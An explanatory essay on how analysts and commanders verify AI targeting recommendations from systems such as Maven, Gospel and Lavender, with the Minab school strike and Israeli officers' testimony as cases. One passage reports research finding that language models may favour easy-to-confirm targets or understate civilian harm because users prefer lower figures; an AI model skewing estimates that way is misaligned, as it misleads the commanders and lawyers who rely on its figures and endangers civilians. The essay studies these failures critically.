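# How human operators check automated targeting recommendations using independent information

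## How automated targeting recommendations are made and what there is to check

An automated targeting recommendation is a computer system's proposal that a particular person, object or place is a military target. It comes from a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person then accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. With a decision-support system, the operators are responsible for catching mistakes before a strike. Operators here means everyone who reviews or approves a recommendation, from analyst to commander.

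Armed forces have used simpler software of this kind for decades, for example to detect aircraft for air defence. Machine learning has widened the range of what the software can propose, and the number of proposals has grown with it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites official Israeli figures of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American system Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began in late February 2026. The explainer puts this at about ten times what was possible before Maven.

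### From raw data to a strike decision

A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, gives a worked example close to what the American system does. In the example, analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in their area. Sensors and people have already gathered intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of vehicles hidden at a site, and social media posts from residents who have noticed unusual military traffic.

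The software then fuses this material by putting it in one place and linking the items that concern the same site. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.

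The next step is detection or scoring. A computer-vision model marks shapes in an image that resemble the vehicles or launchers in its training data. Other models estimate how likely a building or person is to belong to the enemy. In the memo's example, the analysts receive a ranked list, and each entry lists a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians.

An analyst picks a target from the list and asks for ways to strike it. The software pairs aircraft with munitions. Then new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The munition available has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the greater danger to civilians, and the commander decides. In Maven, the user can send the strike order and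 watch the result in the same interface.

Most fixed sites reach the commander through a slower process, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drawing on interviews with former officials. The United States has compiled target lists over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise them. Human reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a reviewer notices an anomaly, the images are commonly sent to computer-vision software that compares old and new pictures in fine detail. Software can therefore either propose a target or help to check it.

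Commanders make the final decision, but intelligence staff perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, according to an estimate cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues. The staff start from a list that the software has already filtered, and few people will ever look at what it left out.

### What Maven, Gospel and Lavender produce

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is now the main American targeting platform. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told Al-Monitor (2026) that it is "essentially an overlay" of sensor data, satellite images, intelligence on enemy troops and the positions of friendly forces. Its most basic output is a detection, shown as a yellow box around something in an image, with a location. Blue boxes mark areas that forces must not strike.

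Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven in late 2024, which let commanders generate target lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An operator can use a photograph to check whether a target is a radar, but not whether it should be struck first, because that depends on a judgement about the enemy's plans.

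Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. A statement by the Israeli military (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026) describes a tool that combines separate datasets and points an analyst to objects with a greater potential link to an armed group. The analyst examines the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack.

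Lavender deals with people, and accounts differ on what it produces. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on an investigation by +972 Magazine, write that it scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers reportedly trained it on data about known members so that it could look for similar characteristics in other people. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, says it is not a list of confirmed militants, and does not mention a score. How carefully anyone reviewed the names is also disputed. Another tool, Where's Daddy, reportedly uses phone locations to detect when a listed person has gone home.

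Detections are easier to check than scores for membership of an armed group, because a second person can look at the same picture and disagree. Membership can't be seen, so a reviewer has to test a score against calls, documents and informants. A score of 80 can be read as an 80 percent chance of membership only if someone has compared past scores with cases where the truth was later established.

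### How a recommendation can be wrong

A recommendation contains several claims: what the thing is, whose it is, where it is now, and whether the law permits attacking it. Any one of these claims can be wrong even if the others are correct. Of the examples below, only the school is a real case.

| What is wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified object | Software labels a farm truck under netting as a rocket launcher | Fresh imagery, preferably from another angle or another type of sensor |
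| Wrong identity | A man resembles a militant in the data because he often phones his brother, who is one | The content of intercepted calls; human sources who know the family |
| Wrong or changed location | The right man's phone is in his cousin's car | Live video of the site; a human source nearby |
| Outdated record | A database lists a naval building that has become a primary school | New imagery beside old; maps, business listings, the school's own web pages |
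| Correct facts, protected status | The wanted commander is exactly where the system puts him, in a hospital bed and too badly wounded to fight | Lists of protected sites; medical and humanitarian organisations; human sources |

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, repeats these figures and cites a Ukrainian drone developer's complaint that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Maven has by all accounts improved a great deal since 2024, so 60 percent is not a reliable estimate of its current accuracy. The drop in poor conditions remains the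 more useful finding, because an average hides such variation. An enemy can also cause misclassification deliberately, for example by feeding false signals to the sensors.

On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. A preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible, and people briefed on it told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the site gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

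One analyst flagged the changes to the building in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times after it had changed, and nobody updated the entry.

A real case can fit more than one row of the table. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the Minab strike to a probable intelligence error. According to a digest by Newser, the Post also reported that the school appeared on a US list of targets and that someone may have mistaken it for a military building. If so, the case involved misclassification as well as an outdated record, and a school is also a protected place whatever the database calls it. It is also unclear what part software played. In March,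 Albergotti's sources blamed people and the lists they had built. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Both accounts could be true, since software that reads a wrong entry will pass the error on. In either case, a current picture of the site would have alerted the person reviewing the target.

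Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts get more open-source material about civilian activity. Maven cannot correct the authoritative database by itself, so a person still has to do it.

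### Three activities that all pass for checking

When an army says a human checked a target, it may mean any of three things, and Minab shows how much they differ.

The reviewer may only reread the target's name, category, coordinates and confidence level in the output. This catches slips, such as coordinates that fall in the sea. It would not have caught the error at Minab, because the entry was internally consistent, describing a military building beside a military base.

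The reviewer may also open the image or intercept behind the recommendation and find, for example, that a supposed launcher is a farm truck. This check might have worked at Minab. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to around 2019, and the fence was there by 2016, so a close look could have shown that something had changed. But an old image can't show later changes, and a reviewer who has already read "naval facility" in the record has little reason to study the walls.

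The reviewer may also consult a source that the system did not use. For Minab, that could have been a new satellite image or an internet search. Albergotti notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Only this kind of check is verification in the strict sense, which means comparing a recommendation with independent information before acting on it. Information is independent if it does not come from the system's output and is not based on the same records. A source quoted by The Intercept (2026) described the standard similarly, as corroborating with other intelligence and getting as close as possible to a real-time view of the target and the civilians around it.

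Published procedures are stricter about checking the data behind a recommendation than about consulting other sources. The IDF's rules require an analyst to examine a Gospel suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and to consider further information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". They forbid relying on the tool alone, but leave the analyst considerable discretion over whether additional sources are relevant. American doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that this step is optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab. The legal duty to verify applies regardless of an army's written procedures.

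Data fusion makes outside sources harder to find, because a system that takes in 179 feeds has already used much of what an analyst would once have consulted for a second opinion.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. One of the paper's examples is the British Post Office, which wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, relying on figures from a faulty accounting system that did not use AI. The people using the system believed it despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. In an error of omission, a person fails to act or to notice something because the machine gave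 no alert. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver-assistance system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film.

The obvious fear in targeting is an error of commission, in which the system proposes a school and an officer approves it. Errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem the system did not flag, are easier to overlook, and the repairs to Maven may have made them more likely. Once software flags suspicious entries, a tired reviewer can start to treat unflagged entries as cleared.

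The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. The standard military example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own. A rule that operators must always put their own judgement first would not have prevented the shootdown.

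An army wants its operators to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. An operator who accepted Maven's labels as readily in a dust storm as under a clear sky would have been badly calibrated on the 2024 figures, even if their general opinion of the system was about right.

A single approval does not show whether the operator was affected by automation bias. An operator can search properly, find nothing wrong and still approve a bad target, which is a mistake but not automation bias. Approving a target without checking it does show the bias, even if the target turns out to be good. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the operator looked at, which armies rarely publish.

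### What an operator needs to know about the system

To judge how far to trust a system, an operator needs some idea of how it arrives at its answers. That includes what data it takes in, what its makers built it to find, and where it tends to fail, but it does not require reading code. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train the people who use or approve these systems until they understand the capabilities and limitations well enough to make informed judgements.

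The inputs to a recommendation determine what counts as a second source. An analyst who knows that a building's category comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's database will not treat the same category on another screen as confirmation if that screen draws on the same database.

The purpose of a targeting system is easy to misunderstand. If the reporting on Lavender is right, its makers built it to find people who resemble known militants, and a high score indicates only that resemblance. Relatives, neighbours and people whose work puts them in regular contact with militants may resemble them too. The IDF describes Gospel as a system for identifying objects that deserve an analyst's attention. On these accounts, neither system was designed to determine whether a person or building is a lawful target, so it is a mistake to read its output as such a finding.

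Operators can use a system's known weak points to decide what to check in the time available. Computer vision is less reliable in bad weather or when targets are camouflaged, and any system that draws on a target database may be using an old entry. Language models have less familiar weaknesses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that researchers have observed in experiments and that could plausibly appear in military use. For example, a model may favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or underestimate civilian harm because its users would prefer a lower number. The second is a particular problem for a reviewer because the commander and the lawyer rely on the estimate of civilian harm, among other figures, when they decide whether to go ahead.

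## The case that analysts' checks are a working safeguard

The Israeli military defends its checks partly by playing down the software's role. It says Gospel and Lavender only help an analyst find and compare intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and that the tools produce nothing an analyst could not have reached without them. It calls reports that the tools select targets by themselves "completely false".

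If that is accurate, a Gospel suggestion works much like a search result. It identifies a building, and the analyst then examines the aerial photographs, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents about it. A poor suggestion wastes some of the analyst's time, but it becomes dangerous only if the analyst accepts it.

A standard operating procedure binds every Israeli intelligence officer. Under the written rules, only a trained and authorised analyst may identify a target, and someone else must decide whether to strike it. Before each attack, staff must use all reasonably available information to estimate the civilian harm expected from that particular strike, and they may not approve strikes by category.

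Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, a London defence think tank, says Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. Sylvia also doubted early press accounts that Gospel produced finished targets with casualty estimates attached, because such a system would have been far ahead of anything else in military use and commanders would not have trusted it. Sylvia thought it more likely that software found patterns in the data and people built the targets. The argument about capability is weaker now, since American commanders were generating ranked target lists in Maven by 2026. Sylvia's point about trust is harder to dismiss, because a commander who doubts a machine has good reason to ask several people to cross-check it.

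The Israeli defence therefore rests on redundancy, since a wrong recommendation has to get past an analyst, an approving officer, a lawyer and a commander. Redundancy works best when each of them looks at something the others have not seen. If the last three work from the analyst's file, they can catch bad reasoning and legal mistakes but will probably miss a false fact in the file. The IDF requires analysts to examine a suggestion "independently", but this seems to refer more to their judgement than to their evidence, because they have so much discretion over consulting other sources.

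### The aim of a "complete match"

In November 2023 the IDF wrote on its website that Gospel produces a recommendation for the analyst, and that the goal is a "complete match" between that recommendation and the identification a person makes. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the passage in translation.

A defender can read this as a rule that nothing goes forward unless the analyst's identification matches the machine's. A match is good evidence if the two identifications are made separately, because methods with different weaknesses seldom make the same mistake. To work separately, the analyst would have to identify the target before seeing the machine's answer, but the IDF's wording suggests that the analyst sees the machine's answer first.

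A high rate of agreement is also a poor measure of how well analysts check recommendations. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A careful analyst approves all 90 good ones and one bad one, agreeing with the system 91 percent of the time. A careless analyst approves the same 90 and eight bad ones, agreeing 98 percent of the time. An army that judged analysts by their rate of agreement would rate the careless one higher. To tell which analyst checks better, it would have to know whether some of the recommendations were correct, for instance by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many each analyst caught.

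Sylvia points out that the IDF did not explain what happens when the machine and the analyst disagree. Those are the cases where a check can prevent a bad strike. The IDF later partly addressed this by stating that the decision rests with the analyst.

### How a target gets through the American process

The United States has written down much more of its procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the country's most senior officers, set out the sequence in their doctrine on joint targeting. Two of their older instructions give details on target development (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016) and on no-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015). The military also has selfish reasons to follow them. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a bolded sentence from the 2016 instruction warning that careless target development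 can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

#### Building the target file

Once someone proposes a target, staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* illustrates the folder's purpose with the example of a building that could be an insurgent group's weapons cache or a general store. The folder has to contain the evidence that it is a cache, with sources cited. Staff build the folder in three stages, and the target cannot move past a stage until the folder contains the minimum data for it.

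The new information at this point is whatever the targeting staff collect or request, such as fresh images or intercepts. In a crisis they may shorten their analysis of the enemy system the target belongs to, but they must still compile enough intelligence for the later reviews.

In the last stage, a certified analyst measures the exact point that the weapon should hit. The record lists the dates, the images used, the analyst who took the measurement and the person who checked its quality. Anyone who revalidates the point later must look at current imagery to confirm the "status and function" of whatever stands there. This check is the most likely to reveal that a military building has become something else. However, a building can change its use well within the recommended intervals between reviews. In 2016, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that commands revalidate points every five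 years and review the target lists attached to war plans at least every three years.

#### Vetting by other intelligence agencies

In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the commander's staff examine the target. Popular Science names the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. Of all the steps before the final approach, vetting is the most likely to bring in independent information, because each agency may have intercepts, informants' reports or pictures that the targeting staff have never seen.

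Vetting is optional under the doctrine, and the joint force commander starts it for targets that seem especially likely to be mischaracterised or to serve civilians as well as the enemy. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against vetting every target, saying this would strain the agencies and take resources away from the riskiest cases. An agency's objection does not bind the commander. Vetting is meant to clarify the uncertainty about a target, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

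There is a sensible argument for concentrating scarce analysts on doubtful targets. But a commander then has to suspect a target before consulting the people who could confirm the suspicion, and the worst errors may look ordinary in the file. The doctrine's partial remedy is that the agencies should have another chance to raise their concerns before the commander decides, particularly if a long time has passed since the target was approved for the list.

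#### Validation against law and orders

A board then decides whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and against whom forces may fire. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list. If conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions, it goes onto a restricted list.

Validation mainly contributes legal and operational judgement. A lawyer can send a folder back if the evidence in it is thin or does not support the legal conclusion. But the board generally works from the facts it is given. If a folder describes the target as a naval headquarters, the members will consider whether attacking a naval headquarters is permitted, which it usually is in a war with that navy.

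#### No-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm

The no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, including hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. The 2015 instruction has separate procedures for nominating, verifying and approving entries, and for changing their status. The doctrine requires the list to be updated continuously. The list can include information that is independent of the targeting staff, such as the site coordinates that aid organisations often give armed forces.

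However, it protects only what someone has entered. In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also refer to protected category codes, which record what a facility is for. If staff use these codes to compare targets with protected sites, the comparison will not flag a school that still has a military code.

Certified staff also estimate the harm that each suitable weapon would do to nearby civilians. Under the 2018 doctrine, nobody may authorise a strike based on these estimates alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the secretary of defense or the president. Estimating the harm also gives staff a second chance to study the target's surroundings, and they may notice a playground that an earlier analyst had no reason to look for.

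#### Positive identification before the attack

After the commander approves a target, American forces commonly require positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that what they are about to hit is a lawful military target. This check uses the most recent evidence in the process, which can come from a pilot's sensors, live drone video or soldiers close enough to see the site. None of this evidence needs to pass through the database that produced the target.

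How much a final check before the strike adds depends on the weapon. A drone crew may watch a house for hours and call off the strike if children appear. A cruise missile flies to stored coordinates and nobody needs to be watching when it arrives, so the last check may be the human review a day or two earlier. Under the 2016 instruction, only specialised support agencies may produce and maintain aimpoints for Tomahawks, the type of missile used at Minab. Another group of trained people therefore examines the coordinates, although this does not establish who is inside the building.

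### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The joint manuals publicly available in this much detail date from 2015 to 2018, and some details may have changed since. On 8 June, the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued an instruction on targeting by individual units, which covers the measurement of coordinates, estimates of civilian harm and the modernisation of targeting systems. The Air Force wrote it to be consistent with joint doctrine, so the basic sequence probably still holds. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the normal planning cycle, and another revision, in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), treats it as a process rather than a type of mission.

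The changes around the doctrine have been larger. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which is meant to secure its funding. The administration has also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created on Congress's orders to develop training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Congress would have to change the law before the center could be closed. The article also includes a counterargument from David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use at the pace and scale of a war with China.

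Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the administration has also cut the resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards. Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group it had helped to found. None of this removes a step from the targeting process, but it leaves fewer staff to find out whether the steps worked.

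Some members of Congress want the law to require human checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's defence bill for 2027 that would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a person to do an additional review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI systems involved in the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. Just Security finds that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.

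### How the tools could improve checking

Supporters also argue that these systems improve human checks, because an analyst cannot compare a target with a report that nobody has read. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. He favours using AI in target selection for this reason.

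Bringing scattered sources together helps even when someone has read the report. At Minab, doing so would have put the analyst's 2019 warning beside the entry in the target database. The IDF similarly says its own tools reduce errors by giving analysts the most recent and relevant sources.

The argument is strongest when applied to vetting. According to American doctrine, not every target is vetted because capacity is short. Software could first check all of them for old imagery, a civilian business registered at the address or a mismatch with the no-strike list, and the agencies could then concentrate on the conflicts it found. An ordinary-looking target would get at least some scrutiny even if no commander had doubts about it. For this to work, the software must search sources beyond those that produced the target, and people must keep examining a sample of the targets it passes.

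Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends Maven in similar terms, as a system that sorts and correlates intelligence while people approve the final action. The article concedes, however, that AI-enabled targeting is only as dependable as its data.

Whether analysts check more depends on whether their commanders use the time saved to have each target examined more thoroughly or to ask for more targets. Sylvia expected that proper cross-checking by several people would use up part of the efficiency gained from AI. American figures suggest that much of the gain went into striking more targets. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited a version of the chatbot Grok with contributing to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. The Pentagon chose to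 measure volume, but the number does not prove that anyone hurried, because staff may have prepared and checked many of those targets long before the war.

### Whether practice follows the procedure

The manuals and the Israeli statement describe what staff are supposed to do. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine described very different practices, though the IDF disputes their account. A detailed rule is some evidence of practice, because armies train people on their rules and can punish those who break them, but it is weak evidence of what staff do during the busiest week of a war.

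Neither military has published much that would show whether analysts' checks work. The IDF's statement, updated in October 2026, still summarises the procedure without giving the number of suggestions analysts rejected or any audit results. The public has the American manuals, figures for the number of targets struck, and confirmation from Central Command's leader that forces used advanced AI tools in Iran. The Minab inquiry is still unpublished, so outsiders have to rely on accounts such as Global Security Review's, which maintains that people validated the target with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. The article uses this to defend the software, but if it is right, people did check the target and the check failed.

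Casualty totals also can't show whether analysts' checks work. Sylvia argues that Israeli commanders knew roughly how many civilians their strikes would kill and approved the strikes anyway. If so, a high death toll is compatible with careful verification, because verification establishes whether a target is military, and a commander may accept great harm to civilians to hit a real one.

Armed forces can reasonably keep individual files secret, since an enemy could learn from them which disguises work, but they have less reason to withhold totals. The 2016 instruction already requires American staff to record who measured and reviewed each aimpoint, when, and from which images, and why they moved a target on or off a list. The Pentagon could use such records to publish the share of targets that were vetted, the typical age of the imagery and the share that reviewers rejected, without identifying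 a single site. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened, even after grave harm to civilians.

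## The case that checking becomes a formality in wartime

Israel's written rules require an analyst to examine every suggested target, but some of the people who did that work say the examination took seconds in late 2023. Abraham (2024) reported their accounts in *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. His six unnamed sources were Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

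### What the officers described

In earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man belonged to Hamas's military wing, and find out where he lived and when he was at home. That was manageable for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the military wing a target, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior ones, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., and it turned to Lavender to find them.

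At first staff used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, they manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then approved the use of its lists wholesale. The officers said that from then on they had to treat a listing much like an order. Nothing required them to ask why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. Four of the officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people, a number B. described as the peak.

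For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name probably meant a mistake. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, often by listening to a voice, and spent about 20 seconds on each. He felt he had "zero added value as a human". Officers still had to consider the expected civilian deaths, but two of them said the army had fixed the acceptable number in advance, at up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant. Tracking software then alerted them when the man seemed to be at home. Sometimes he was not there when the bomb fell, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

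Two of the officers defended this way of working. One thought it worth an analyst's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong person. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A grieving analyst may indeed be a poor judge of who deserves to be on a list. But a sample only shows roughly how many names are wrong, and someone has to look at each person to find out which ones.

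### What 90 percent accuracy leaves for a reviewer to catch

If the sample result held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so the number could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. This can't be read as a number of deaths, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked.

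The 90 percent must refer to the people Lavender selected, not everyone it assessed. Lavender reportedly rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. If 40,000 of them were militants, and the software classified 90 percent of militants and 90 percent of civilians correctly, it would flag 36,000 militants and 226,000 civilians, far more people than were on the reported list.

The real error rate may well have been higher than 10 percent. The sample was checked for links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and a person can have such a link without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which would have led the software to classify people with similar habits as militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise concluded that four digital tools the Israeli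 military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The sample was also taken at a single point in time, and officers later changed the score a person needed to count as a target.

Checking a target's sex does little to reduce these errors. Suppose 10 of 100 listed people are not militants, and two of those 10 are women. The check removes the two women and leaves 98 men, eight of them civilians, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8. The true proportion of women is unknown, but most of the mistakes the officers described involved men. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. Lavender also flagged police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

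In nearly all these cases an officer would hear a male voice, just as they would if the target were a militant. A useful check would need evidence that can distinguish a militant from his brother, and the content of their calls might do so. Being a man does not meet either of the conditions the IDF gives for a lawful target in its reply to the investigation, which are belonging to an organised armed group or taking a direct part in hostilities.

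### How volume, rank and habit turn review into approval

A review can also become a formality without anyone breaking a rule. If the rule is that an analyst must approve each target, an analyst who spends 20 seconds on each approval has complied with it. Critics of these systems give several reasons why wartime reviews tend to become formalities.

The number of targets is one source of pressure to shorten the review. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, called people a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. He proposed software that could produce tens of thousands of targets, though he wrote that people would still decide whether to attack. An army that builds such software without adding analysts speeds up only the finding of targets, and it will be tempted to speed up approval by shortening the review. The officers' accounts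 fit this. One of them said that if a strike fell through, he moved on, because there were "another 36,000 waiting".

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, makes a similar argument from the army's own figures. The Israeli Air Force attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour, while Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to assess them. He considers it implausible that so few people could have reviewed the targets diligently. But those 100 hours ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how anyone reviewed Lavender's output, though they are good evidence of haste in general.

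Superiors add to the pressure, and B. recalled them shouting at his team to bring more targets. Another officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, which he later thought was a serious decision for someone at his level. Commanders see little of the work behind a target because intelligence staff do most of it. The analyst can defer to a system that the army has endorsed, and the commander can defer to the analyst. Each has a defensible reason, but neither may have looked at the evidence. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that commanders should have access to the intelligence behind a strike so that they can question the target themselves.

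Habit also weakens checking. B. said his team checked Lavender at first, to make sure it "didn't get confused", and cut back because it was usually right. If nine out of ten names are correct, a careful reviewer will usually find no error, and will have less and less reason to check the next name carefully. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a later commentary by Noah Sylvia, attributes the reported short reviews to a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and "old-fashioned analyst fatigue". Sylvia had earlier described Israeli lawyers signing off on every target, but here doubts that a lawyer examined every strike rigorously, and suggests that legal advice may have shrunk to a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths were within the limit.

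Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a "false sense of security" and can make accidents more likely by giving more work to someone already under stress. She thinks armies are unusually well placed to manage these systems, because they can test equipment at length and control how their people train. She therefore does not conclude that armies should avoid them. On this view, requiring human approval protects civilians only if the army also gives the reviewer a manageable job.

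The Arms Control Association reports the same concern about American targeting in the war in Iran, that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". It also writes, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, that the school in Minab was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

### The Israeli denial and the weight of the testimony

The IDF rejected the officers' account. It told The Guardian, which had received the testimony from +972, that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Otherwise it mostly restated its rules, including the one on assessing civilian harm strike by strike. That rule conflicts with the officers' claim that the army fixed limits in advance. The IDF did not say in the statement how long reviews took in October and November 2023.

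A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University appears to contradict the denial that any system makes predictions. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He said the army first used the machine in May 2021. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the talk, so this evidence doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions, but he spoke before the war, so the talk can't show how people made those decisions during it.

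The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose defence Elliott summarises, say that Lavender and Gospel contribute only at a very preliminary stage. Lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the systems' suggestions and, according to Mimran, sometimes send them back. A reasonable number of rejections would be good evidence that the review was real, but Mimran gives no figure. It is also unclear whether suggestions to target junior militants were examined this way at all.

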